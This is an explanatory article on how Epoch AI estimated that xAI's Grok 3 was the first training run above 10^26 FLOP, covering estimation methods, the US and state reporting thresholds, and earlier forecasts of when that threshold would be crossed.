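# Epoch AI's estimate that Grok 3 was the first training run above 10^26 FLOP

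## Training compute and the 10^26 threshold

In February 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, estimated that Elon Musk's company xAI used roughly 4–5×10^26 floating-point operations to train its language model Grok 3. Grok 3 was the first model in the database with an estimate above 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

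An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the US government. President Trump revoked the order four weeks before Grok 3 came out, but legislators have since written the threshold into state law.

### What the number counts

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Training a large model consists almost entirely of these operations, so their total number is a fair measure of the computation used. 10^26 FLOP is a hundred trillion trillion operations.

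FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second. Some writers use "FLOPs" for the total number of operations and "FLOPS" for the speed, a distinction that *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) explains. The H100, the Nvidia chip on which xAI trained Grok 3, peaks at about 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At that speed, a single H100 would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, which is why companies link tens of thousands of chips into one cluster.

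A training run is the long computation that adjusts a model's parameters, the numerical weights that determine its output, to fit data. A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens. Post-training then refines the model through fine-tuning on chosen examples and through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Training compute is the total computation in the run that produced the model. It excludes the developer's earlier experiments and any later use of the model. Sources differ on how to count post-training. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods section of its database documentation, counts pretraining in the main figure and records fine-tuning in a separate column, whereas the American laws that use a compute threshold add the stages together.

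Chips can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic less precise but faster, and an H100's peak speed roughly doubles from the 16-bit to the 8-bit format. Epoch counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. Two runs on the same chips over the same weeks can therefore differ by up to a factor of two in FLOP because of the format alone, although the 8-bit run does not necessarily improve the model twice as much.

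No training run sustains its chips' peak speed, because the chips have to wait for data from memory and from one another. A run's utilisation is the share of peak speed it achieves. Epoch puts this at around 30 to 50% for typical large runs.

### Two ways to estimate the total

If a developer publishes its total, Epoch simply records it. Otherwise it has two main methods. One starts from the hardware:

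training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Epoch's own example is ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI disclosed that the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, which is to say 2,500 days on one V100 (an older Nvidia chip) or one day on 2,500 of them. It gave no number format, so Epoch assumed 16-bit, at which a V100 peaks at 125 trillion FLOP/s, and it assumed a utilisation of 30%. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the sum is:

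2,500 × 86,400 s × 125×10^12 FLOP/s × 0.3 ≈ 8.1×10^21 FLOP

The 10^26 FLOP threshold is about 12,000 times this estimate. The chip-days are the only figure in the calculation that came from OpenAI. If Epoch had assumed 50% utilisation, its estimate would have been 1.35×10^22 FLOP.

The other method ignores the hardware and counts the operations that the model's design and data require:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

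The six in the formula is the number of FLOP per parameter for each training token. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes twice as many operations, adding another 4. A developer that goes through its data more than once multiplies by the number of passes. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, only the parameters in those parts count. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, at 3.8×10^25 FLOP. By the formula, that corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens.

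Epoch prefers to estimate training compute by counting operations, because this method doesn't require guessing utilisation. It does require the number of parameters and tokens, which leading companies mostly don't disclose. For Grok 3, Epoch worked from hardware and training time. When the hardware is also unclear, Epoch uses a cruder method, inferring a model's compute from its benchmark scores based on the relation between scores and compute in models whose compute it knows. In a test on such models, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

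Each estimate in the database has a confidence label that represents a 90% range. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of about 31. If only utilisation is uncertain, the estimate is labelled "confident". If both the duration and the hardware are uncertain, it is typically labelled "speculative". Epoch's example is OpenAI's GPT-4, whose figure of 2.1×10^25 FLOP rests on secondhand reporting. A range shows which side of a threshold a model falls on only if the estimate is far enough from the threshold.

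### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The term covered models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that were good at tasks posing a serious risk to security or could easily be modified to be good at them. One of the order's examples was a model that makes it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons.

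Companies had to tell the government about their current and planned training, who held the model's weights, and how they protected the training process and the weights from intruders. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous capabilities. Section 4.2 did not cap training or require a licence.

A definition by capability is hard to apply to a model that does not yet exist. The order left the Secretary to set technical conditions and supplied provisional ones. Under these, the reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

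The order set a separate threshold for computing clusters, covering machines in a single data centre with network links of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. That peak equals about 101,000 H100s at the 16-bit rate or half as many at the 8-bit rate, and the order did not specify which rate to use. A cluster of that capacity, at 40% utilisation, would perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The order also combined the cluster and 10^26 thresholds in a planned rule under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained models that met both.

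Section 4.2 gives no reason for choosing 10^26, and neither does the rule that the Commerce Department proposed the following year to implement it (Federal Register, 2024). In a passage about small businesses, the proposal states that the threshold was then above "all or virtually all models in use". Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's training compute is about a fifth of the threshold. Gupta and colleagues call the number arbitrary, though their survey of policy documents shows the same figure in two other texts from 2023, one by Anderljung and colleagues and one by Alstott.

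### The duty while xAI was training Grok 3

The order bound the Secretary of Commerce directly, and companies only through the Secretary's demands. The Secretary could make these demands under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defence. On 26 January 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models.

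In September 2024 the bureau proposed following the survey with an ongoing reporting requirement. Companies would report each quarter any training run above 10^26 operations, including runs planned for the next six months, and would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. The proposal counted fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training. It also counted a combined multiplication and addition as two operations, as Epoch does. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. The rule was still a proposal in mid-November, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI law and policy.

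The 10^26 threshold was in force in late 2024, while Grok 3 was in training, but it was applied through a survey from January. The proposed rule does not name the companies that received the survey. If xAI was among them and reported on Grok 3, its answer is confidential, because the Defense Production Act forbids publication unless the President determines that withholding the information is contrary to the national defence. No report on Grok 3 is publicly known, so outsiders were left to estimate the size of the training run.

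President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, and reported this to Congress that March in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). xAI launched Grok 3 on 17 February, so the first publicly known model above the federal threshold appeared after the threshold had been revoked. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 returned to government review of the most advanced models by other means. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that companies take part voluntarily and that a classified benchmark of a model's cyber capabilities determines whether the order covers it.

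### The threshold in later law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, uses a 10^26 threshold, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The act defines a "frontier model" as any foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to the statutory text reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A model listed just below 10^26 in Epoch's main column could therefore exceed the threshold under California law. The act also covers anyone who has started training a model and intends to exceed the threshold.

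The bill requires any developer above 10^26 FLOP to publish a high-level transparency report, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Those with annual revenues above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, now defines a frontier model as California does, including post-training compute. An earlier version also used compute to identify large developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment replaced that test with California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Developers will have 72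 hours to report a critical safety incident. As of December 2026, the act is law but not yet in effect. The codified text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), gives 1 January 2027 as its effective date.

The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of 10^26, to identify models that pose "systemic risks". Far more models meet this lower threshold. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1-405B, which are both below half of 10^26.

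Gupta and colleagues object to any compute threshold. They argue that as methods improve, later models can do the same work with fewer operations and so fall below a fixed threshold. They cite a group of image classifiers whose accuracy rose from 81.8% to 84.4% in less than a year while the operations they needed fell by 42%. The example is weaker than it looks, because those are the operations needed to run a finished model on one image, while the legal thresholds apply to training. Epoch AI defends training compute as a useful proxy for capability because it correlates with benchmark scores, but warns that a fast-growing number of models will exceed a fixed threshold.

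California's legislature made some provision for the threshold becoming outdated. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must advise on whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a model falls under those definitions. Without access to the developer's records, outsiders have to estimate training compute from chips and training time or from parameters and tokens.

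## Forecasts of the first run above 10^26, up to early 2025

Researchers were extrapolating the growth of training compute years before any model came near 10^26 FLOP, most of them by fitting a line to past models and extending it. From mid-2024, when xAI was building its cluster in Memphis, outsiders could also estimate how much training compute a known set of chips could supply.

### Forecasts from 2018 to 2022

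OpenAI's 2018 analysis "AI and Compute" found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, according to the passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*. That is almost elevenfold growth a year, but growth then slowed. According to the forum post *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, the record doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018 but less than once between 2018 and 2021. To return to OpenAI's trend, a developer would have needed about 100 times the compute of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Epoch estimates that GPT-3 used 3×10^23 FLOP, so the trend implied a run of about 3×10^25 FLOP in 2021. It would have passed 10^26 some six months later, around three years before Grok 3.

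Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, forecast spending instead. In her 2020 model of when transformative AI might arrive, she projected that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025 and assumed that a dollar would then buy 4×10^17 FLOP. Multiplying the two gives 4×10^26 FLOP, which is within the range of Epoch's estimate for Grok 3.

The match was partly luck. In 2022 Cotra raised her figure to 3.8×10^18 FLOP per dollar, because newer chips were faster, big companies paid less for them than she had assumed, and utilisation had improved. At that price, $1 billion would buy almost ten times Grok 3's compute. By then she was also less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a run by 2025.

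Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's numbers with those from a 2022 tournament on existential risk. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) expected the largest run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. At the superforecasters' median price for computation, that buys about 2.5×10^25 FLOP, a quarter of the threshold. This FLOP figure is probably too low, since the tournament asked for the retail price of chips and large buyers pay less. The spending forecast was also too low. The tournament closed in October 2022, and by the following year Epoch's estimate for the most expensive run to date had passed $35 million. Many of the superforecasters had multiplied current costs by a modest factor.

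Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, made a more accurate forecast in a 2021 short story about how he imagined the next few years. In the story, the best model in 2024 had used 5×10^25 FLOP. Daniel Filan remarked how close this was to the real figure in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, a 2024 podcast interview with Epoch's director. Epoch's estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra, then the largest model it had an estimate for, was also 5×10^25 FLOP.

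Later forecasts relied on a trend that Sevilla, Heim and colleagues reported in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). They found that training compute had doubled roughly every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months since the early 2010s, which is fourfold growth a year.

Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends*, also from 2022, turned this into numerical forecasts. The researchers simulated 10,000 paths in which growth began at the recent pace and gradually slowed towards the older one, with the timing of the slowdown varying between paths. They gave 75% of the weight to a scenario in which fast growth could last about eight more years. Their median forecast for the largest model in 2025 was about 8×10^25 FLOP, with a range from 2×10^25 to 1.4×10^26.

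Epoch's estimate for Grok 3 is about three times the top of that range. The projected timing was much closer. At one doubling every six months, the median projection takes about two months to grow from 8×10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. If the 2025 figure is for the start of the year, the projection crosses the threshold around March 2025, within weeks of Grok 3's release. Epoch said the numbers were projections of past trends, not its best guess about the future.

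### Prediction markets

In February 2024, the forecasting website Metaculus opened a question based on the executive order's reporting requirement. *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether the government would judge, before 2026, that a model had been trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. The 32 forecasters put the probability at 90%. Because a yes required both a training run of that size and a government statement that it had happened, the forecasters must have thought the run itself at least 90% likely.

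Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, probably because President Trump revoked the order that day. Grok 3 came out too late to count for or against the forecasters.

Bettors on Manifold, a site that uses play money, traded on narrower questions. Among the markets listed alongside *How much FLOP will be used to train the best language model*, one gave a 52% chance that a training run in China would exceed 10^26 FLOP before 2026, and another gave a 53% chance that this would happen before 2027. Another year of fourfold growth in training compute should raise the chance by far more than one percentage point, so these prices are weak evidence of what bettors believed. A third market gave a 22% chance that a state space model, an alternative to the design that most language models use, would be trained with more than 10^26 FLOP before the end of 2025.

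Forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament overestimated growth in compute but underestimated progress on benchmarks, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy.

### Extending the trend from GPT-4

In May 2024, Epoch AI updated its growth rate for training compute, using three times as many compute estimates as before. *Training compute of frontier AI models* gives a rate of 4.1x a year for notable models since 2010. For frontier models, which it defines as those among the ten largest at their release, the rate was 5.3x over the whole period but about 4.2x after 2018. The training compute of the largest models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind grew about 5x a year, and that of Meta's grew about 7x. Epoch recommended 4–5x a year as a summary of past growth and a baseline for future growth.

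Epoch tested its growth rate of 4–5x a year on existing models. Starting from GPT-3 in May 2020, growth of 4x a year gives 1×10^25 FLOP for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and growth of 5x gives 3×10^25. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, 2.1×10^25, falls between the two. For December 2023, when Google announced Gemini Ultra, the same calculation gives 4–8×10^25, compared with an estimate of 5×10^25. Epoch had already used both models to work out the growth rate, so this was not a test on new data. With only the data from before GPT-3, it would have had to allow for growth of anywhere from 3x to 7x a year.

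The time a trend takes to reach the threshold is:

years to 10^26 = log(10^26 ÷ starting compute) ÷ log(annual growth factor)

The threshold is 4.76 times GPT-4's compute. Growth of 4x a year covers that in 1.13 years and growth of 5x in 0.97 years, so a trend starting from GPT-4 crosses 10^26 in March or April 2024. By 17 February 2025, when xAI launched Grok 3, it has reached 3.1–4.7×10^26. Other starting points give similar results:

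| Starting model | Estimated compute | 10^26 crossed, at 5x and 4x a year | Record on 17 February 2025, at 4x and 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 3×10^23 | January and August 2024 | 2.1×10^26 and 6.0×10^26 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1×10^25 | March and April 2024 | 3.1×10^26 and 4.7×10^26 |
| Gemini Ultra (December 2023) | 5×10^25 | May and June 2024 | 2.6×10^26 and 3.4×10^26 |

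Every version puts the first training run above 10^26 FLOP in 2024, six to thirteen months too early. The results for the size of the largest run as of February 2025 are close to Epoch's estimate of 4–5×10^26 FLOP for Grok 3, though most are slightly low.

The available hardware could have supported a run above 10^26 FLOP in 2024. In August of that year, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examined whether power, chip production, data or latency would stop training compute from growing 4x a year. It concluded that runs of 2×10^29 FLOP, two thousand times the threshold, would probably be feasible by 2030. Meta had just trained Llama 3.1-405B with about 4×10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s in 72 days. At the same rate, that cluster would have reached 10^26 FLOP in 180 days, which is within the nine-month limit that Epoch's report assumed for training runs.

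### Why the trend got the size right and the date wrong

The record for training compute rises only when a company releases a larger model, so it falls below the steadily rising trend line between releases and catches up when a release is large enough. Grok 3 had eight to ten times the estimated compute of Gemini Ultra, which came out 14 months earlier. On trend, compute would have grown by a factor of five to seven over that time.

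Grok 3 exceeded the previous largest model by so much that it was also the first in Epoch's database above 2×10^26 and above 3×10^26. If the executive order had set its threshold at 3×10^26, growth of 4x a year from GPT-4 would have put the crossing in February 2025, the month it happened. The same trend puts the 10^26 crossing almost ten months too early, only because 10^26 is lower in the range between the previous largest model and Grok 3.

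Ege Erdil explained these jumps in Epoch AI's newsletter soon after Grok 3's launch. Training methods keep improving, so a company that waits gets more from the same computation. Each tenfold increase in scale takes new engineering, and attempts often fail. A company also has to buy or rent the whole cluster, though one training run uses up perhaps a tenth of its value. A $300 million run therefore requires about $3 billion of equipment. Companies face many of these obstacles at the same time, so they tend to pause together. Erdil noted a similar lull after GPT-3.

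Sevilla had offered a related explanation for the opposite pattern, smooth growth over many years. He told Filan that developers learn to train at each scale before moving to the next, and that waiting brings better methods and, to a lesser extent, better chips. Both explanations can be true, because the incentive to wait limits growth over several years but does not determine the month in which a company releases its next large model.

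Epoch dates models by their public release, which may also explain some of the delay. Sevilla said in the same interview that companies' internal models might be two to four times larger than released models. Two to four times Gemini Ultra's compute is 1–2×10^26 FLOP, so if he was right, a company could have passed the threshold privately in 2024, about when the trend predicted.

In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, judged that Grok 3 was "basically on trend" for 4.5x annual growth in training compute. Extrapolating from GPT-4 at that rate gives 3.8×10^26 FLOP for Grok 3's launch date. But he added that other companies did not seem to have released and kept in service any model with much more compute than GPT-4, so the rest of the industry was below the trend that Grok 3 had returned to.

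Greenblatt expected growth in training compute to slow to about 3.5x a year. This is the product of the growth in training spending, 2.6x a year, and the growth in computation per dollar, 1.35x a year. The rest of the past growth had come from longer training runs, and he doubted that companies would keep lengthening them. Epoch AI's more recent figure for frontier language models is still about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4x to 6x.

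### Forecasts from the Memphis cluster

By the summer of 2024, xAI was publicly known to be building a cluster of 100,000 H100s, and Musk had said that Grok 3 would come out at the end of the year. Commenters on an online forum used the hardware method to make a rough forecast, estimating that training on the full cluster would take about 1.6×10^26 FLOP over two months and up to 5×10^26 over six. These figures correspond to 16-bit training at a utilisation slightly above 30%. One commenter concluded that Grok 3 could be trained with no more than about 2.7×10^26 FLOP if xAI kept to Musk's schedule.

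Forecasts depended heavily on the number of working chips. While it was still unclear how many were running, another commenter assumed that xAI would train Grok 3 on about 30,000 and estimated the run at roughly the 10^26 FLOP threshold.

Epoch's later estimate is well above 2.7×10^26 FLOP and close to the commenters' figure for a six-month run. xAI missed Musk's date by about seven weeks, which gave it time for a longer run than they had assumed. They correctly predicted the cluster but underestimated the total compute.

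Erdil estimated that Grok 3 used about 3×10^26 FLOP, and he expected the same of the models that other leading companies would release later in 2025. His Grok 3 figure does not count as a forecast, because he mentions the launch event in the same article. He thought the other companies would typically train on around 100,000 H100s, possibly in 8-bit. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size needs 88 days to perform 3×10^26 FLOP in 16-bit, or 44 days in 8-bit.

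Knowing about a particular cluster narrows a forecast because it replaces a guess about the whole industry's spending with quantities that vary much less, such as utilisation and the length of the run. Epoch estimated that training compute for notable models grew 4.4x a year between February 2022 and May 2024, with a 90% range of 1.5x to 11.8x. Extrapolating from GPT-4 at the two ends of that range puts the crossing anywhere from late 2023 to early 2027. By comparison, 100,000 H100s training in 16-bit at 30 to 50% utilisation for two to six months would perform between 1.6×10^26 and 7.8×10^26 FLOP, all above the threshold. Once the full cluster was running, whether xAI crossed the threshold depended mainly on the company using all of it for a single model for a month or two.

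A forecast based on one company's cluster is possible only a few months ahead, when the company is already installing the chips. Cotra and Epoch wrote three to five years before the first run above 10^26 FLOP, and xAI did not exist until 2023. A forecast of this kind also cannot establish who will be first, since another developer may already be training a larger model on chips the public does not know about.

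## How Epoch AI estimated Grok 3's training compute in February 2025

Epoch AI based its estimate of Grok 3's training compute on xAI's statements about roughly how many chips it had, when pretraining ended, and how the run compared with that of its previous model, Grok 2. These statements came mostly from Elon Musk's posts and the launch livestream. When xAI launched Grok 3, it did not disclose the model's parameter count, the number of training tokens or the total FLOP.

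### Colossus and the training period

xAI trained Grok 3 on Colossus, the cluster it built in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus*, quoted a post of 2 September 2024 in which Musk announced that xAI had brought 100,000 H100s online over the weekend, after 122 days of work. Musk had already posted on 22 July that training in Memphis had started at about 4:20 that morning, according to Converge Digest. Both posts can be true if xAI began on part of the cluster and added chips over the next six weeks. Musk did not reveal how many chips were working on Grok 3 at any given time.

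Pretraining finished in early January 2025, according to Teslarati's summary of the livestream. If it ended on 5 January, xAI had the full cluster for 125 days.

During the livestream, xAI also said that it had doubled Colossus to 200,000 chips in a further 92 days. For most of the run, Grok 3 could not have had all 200,000 chips, although Buntz (2025), in *Musk's xAI launches Grok 3*, credited the model partly to a "200,000-GPU supercluster". Even if xAI began the expansion on the day it announced the first 100,000 chips, 92 days of work would have lasted until 3 December, about a month before pretraining ended.

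In January 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* still described the expansion as a future step that would serve the model after Grok 3. xAI wrote in its launch announcement, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), that it was "preparing to train even larger models" on the 200,000 chips.

If xAI did add all 100,000 new chips to the run on 3 December, they would have contributed about 1.1×10^26 FLOP by 5 January at 40% utilisation. Some of them were H200s, which have more memory than H100s but about the same peak speed. The new chips may have contributed more to post-training, which was still under way when xAI launched the model.

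### The comparison with Grok 2

xAI's other clue was a multiplier, but the company and the press applied it to different things. Tom's Hardware reported in January that pretraining Grok 3 had taken 10 times the compute of Grok 2, and Teslarati's summary of the livestream has "over 10x". Ege Erdil took the range of 10 to 15 times from the same livestream in Epoch AI's *AI progress is about to speed up*. In Buntz's account, the multiplier describes the machines: Colossus was ten times as powerful as xAI's previous supercomputer, and Musk said the real value could be closer to 15. In its written announcement, xAI claimed 10 times the compute of "previous state-of-the-art models", without naming any.

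The 15 may be a ratio of chip counts. Musk's figures for the number of chips used to train Grok 2 fell over time. In 2024 he told an interviewer that training took about 20,000 H100s, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Elon Musk*, and Hetzner later reported around 15,000. In Business Today's *The Birth of Grok-3*, a dramatised retelling of the Grok 3 launch, an engineer recalls that xAI could barely keep 8,000 running at once, and Musk puts the effective number at 6,500. Dividing 100,000 by 6,500 gives 15.4. This equals the ratio of training compute only if both runs lasted equally long at the same utilisation.

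Epoch AI estimates Grok 2's training compute at 3.0×10^25 FLOP, about 1.4 times its estimate for GPT-4. The Grok 2 estimate is plausible for any of Musk's chip counts. At 40% utilisation, training would have taken 135 days on 6,500 H100s, 59 days on 15,000 or 44 days on 20,000.

### Epoch's figure

In February 2025, Epoch estimated that Grok 3's training used 4–5×10^26 FLOP. The entry in its database, which appears in *Compute-intensive models*, is 4.64×10^26. Epoch explains in a short note that it used the training time on a cluster of 100,000 H100s, along with xAI's statements that Grok 2 used more compute than GPT-4 (which Epoch puts at 2.1×10^25 FLOP) and that Grok 3 used around 15 times as much as Grok 2.

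The note links to the full calculation but does not give the number of training days, the utilisation or the number format, so it does not show how Epoch weighed the hardware against the comparison with Grok 2. Fifteen times Epoch's estimate for Grok 2 is 4.5×10^26 FLOP, which is close to its Grok 3 estimate, while fifteen times GPT-4's compute is 3.2×10^26 FLOP, which is well below it.

The second decimal in 4.64×10^26 conveys more precision than these inputs can support. xAI's multiplier alone varies by half.

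### Three checks on the figure

The calculations in this part are not Epoch's. They test its result against the public evidence in three ways.

Ten to fifteen times Epoch's Grok 2 estimate of 3.0×10^25 FLOP is 3.0–4.5×10^26 FLOP, and Epoch's figure for Grok 3 is just above this range. This is weak support for the figure, because Epoch used the same multiplier to reach it and derived the Grok 2 estimate from similar statements by xAI and Musk. The tenfold claim in xAI's announcement can also be applied to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the models xAI tested Grok 3 against. Epoch's estimates for them are 3.8×10^25 and 3.6×10^25 FLOP, and ten times those is 3.6–3.8×10^26 FLOP. However, Epoch inferred both estimates from benchmark scores, and xAI may have meant other models.

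At 40% of their 16-bit peak, 100,000 H100s perform 3.4×10^24 FLOP a day, or 3.1×10^26 in 90 days and 4.1×10^26 in 120. To reach Epoch's estimate of 4.64×10^26 FLOP in the 125 days between Musk's September post and early January, xAI would have needed 43% utilisation, which is within the usual range of 30 to 50%. The estimate is therefore feasible if the whole cluster worked on Grok 3 for the whole period. It probably lost some of that time, because the cluster was new and of record size, and its engineers were dealing with mismatched firmware and faulty cables, according to Buntz.

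**GPU-hours.** Buntz wrote that Grok 3 "reportedly" consumed around 200 million GPU-hours. He did not attribute the number to xAI, and he credited the accompanying figures for other models to Wikipedia, so this is the weakest of the inputs. It equals 83 days on 100,000 chips. The sum at 40% utilisation is:

200×10^6 hours × 3,600 s × 989×10^12 FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 2.8×10^26 FLOP

Comparing with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B avoids having to assume a utilisation rate. Buntz lists that model at about 31 million H100-hours, and Epoch puts its training compute at 3.8×10^25 FLOP, which implies 34% utilisation. At the same rate, 200 million hours would yield 2.5×10^26 FLOP.

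To perform 4.64×10^26 FLOP in 200 million GPU-hours, xAI would have needed to run its chips at 65% of their peak 16-bit throughput, far above what large runs normally achieve.

### Explaining the gap

xAI did not disclose which number format it used to train Grok 3. If it trained in 8-bit, the chips' peak speed was double their 16-bit speed, and 4.64×10^26 FLOP in 200 million chip-hours required only 33% utilisation.

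The figure of 200 million GPU-hours could also be incomplete. Training on 100,000 chips for 125 days would take 300 million GPU-hours, which at 40% utilisation would yield 4.3×10^26 FLOP. But Epoch AI's later estimate for Grok 4, xAI's next major model, makes this explanation less likely. Epoch started from what it knew about Grok 3, assumed that xAI had scaled up, and estimated that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. This implies that Grok 3 took fewer than 246 million hours, and even 246 million would require 53% of 16-bit peak to reach 4.64×10^26 FLOP.

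The remaining explanation is that the estimate is too high, and several outside estimates are lower. Erdil's is about 3×10^26 FLOP, and a commenter on an online forum reached the same figure independently of Epoch. He noted that a member of xAI's team had given the multiplier of 10, apparently for compute, whereas Musk had given 15 while discussing how few chips Grok 2 had. Ten times Grok 2's compute is about 3×10^26 FLOP, which 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would perform in about three months. The commenter found that duration plausible if almost everything had worked the first time.

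Epoch may have since lowered its estimate of 4.64×10^26 FLOP. *Power & grid demand*, a later third-party page that draws on Epoch's database, lists Grok 3 at 10^26.5 FLOP, or about 3.2×10^26. Rounding cannot explain the difference, because 4.64×10^26 would round to 10^26.7. The third-party listing does not prove that Epoch revised its estimate, but the lower value fits the reported GPU-hours and the multiplier of 10 better. About 3×10^26 is the better central estimate unless xAI trained in 8-bit.

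### Whether the run exceeded 10^26

Both 3×10^26 and 4.6×10^26 FLOP are well above the 10^26 threshold, so the choice between them matters much less for whether Grok 3 crossed it than for measuring how fast training compute is growing.

Epoch grades its Grok 3 entry "confident", its best grade, which means there is a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of 3 of the estimate. The low end of that range is 1.5×10^26 FLOP. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true value is below 10^26 is about 1%. If the estimate were 3×10^26 with the same factor of 3, the low end would be 10^26 and the chance would rise to 5%.

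Epoch's grade for the estimate is arguably generous. In its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch labels the Grok 3 estimate "high-precision". It gives the Llama 3.1-405B estimate the same label, but Meta had published that model's size and training data. The GPT-4 estimate is based on hardware and training time, like Grok 3's, and is labelled "low-precision". Under Epoch's rules, the grade may drop to "likely", meaning within a factor of 10 either way, if more than the utilisation is uncertain. Epoch's example is MedBERT, a medical language model whose developers reported the chip and the training time but not the number format. For Grok 3, the number format is unknown, the training time is approximate and the utilisation is a guess.

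With a "likely" grade, the range around 4.64×10^26 would extend down to 4.6×10^25, and the chance of a total below the threshold would be about 14%. The grade alone therefore cannot settle the matter. A better test is to ask how wrong each input would have to be:

| Method | Estimate | Condition for a total below 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 2's compute × 10–15 | 3.0–4.5×10^26 | Grok 2 used less than 10^25 FLOP, even at a multiplier of 10 |
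| 100,000 H100s at 40% for 90–120 days | 3.1–4.1×10^26 | The full cluster trained Grok 3 for less than 29 days |
| 200 million GPU-hours at 40% | 2.8×10^26 | Utilisation was below 14% |

For the first condition to hold, Grok 2 would have to have used less than half of GPT-4's estimated training compute, although xAI said it used more. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's total, so xAI could compare Grok 2 only with an outside estimate. But xAI knew Grok 2's total, and if it compared that total with a published estimate of about 2×10^25 FLOP, it is unlikely to have been off by a factor of two.

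The second condition would require a very short run, although xAI had the cluster for about four months and had built it for this model. The third condition, utilisation below 14%, would be less than half the low end of the normal range and would mean xAI wasted most of the world's largest cluster.

Any compute used in post-training would add to the total. xAI described the reinforcement learning behind Grok 3's reasoning mode as "unprecedented" in scale and said at launch that training was continuing. Erdil doubted that xAI had yet used much compute for reinforcement learning, because Grok 3 was only somewhat better at competition mathematics than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

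### Reliance on xAI's own statements

Almost all of this evidence comes from xAI, and Musk had an interest in making Grok 3 sound large. Epoch acknowledges in its work on Grok 4 that xAI's public statements "are often vague". The three checks are also not fully independent. If Musk exaggerated the size of the cluster, the estimate from chips and time would be too high, and the GPU-hours figure might be too, if it was calculated from the same chip count.

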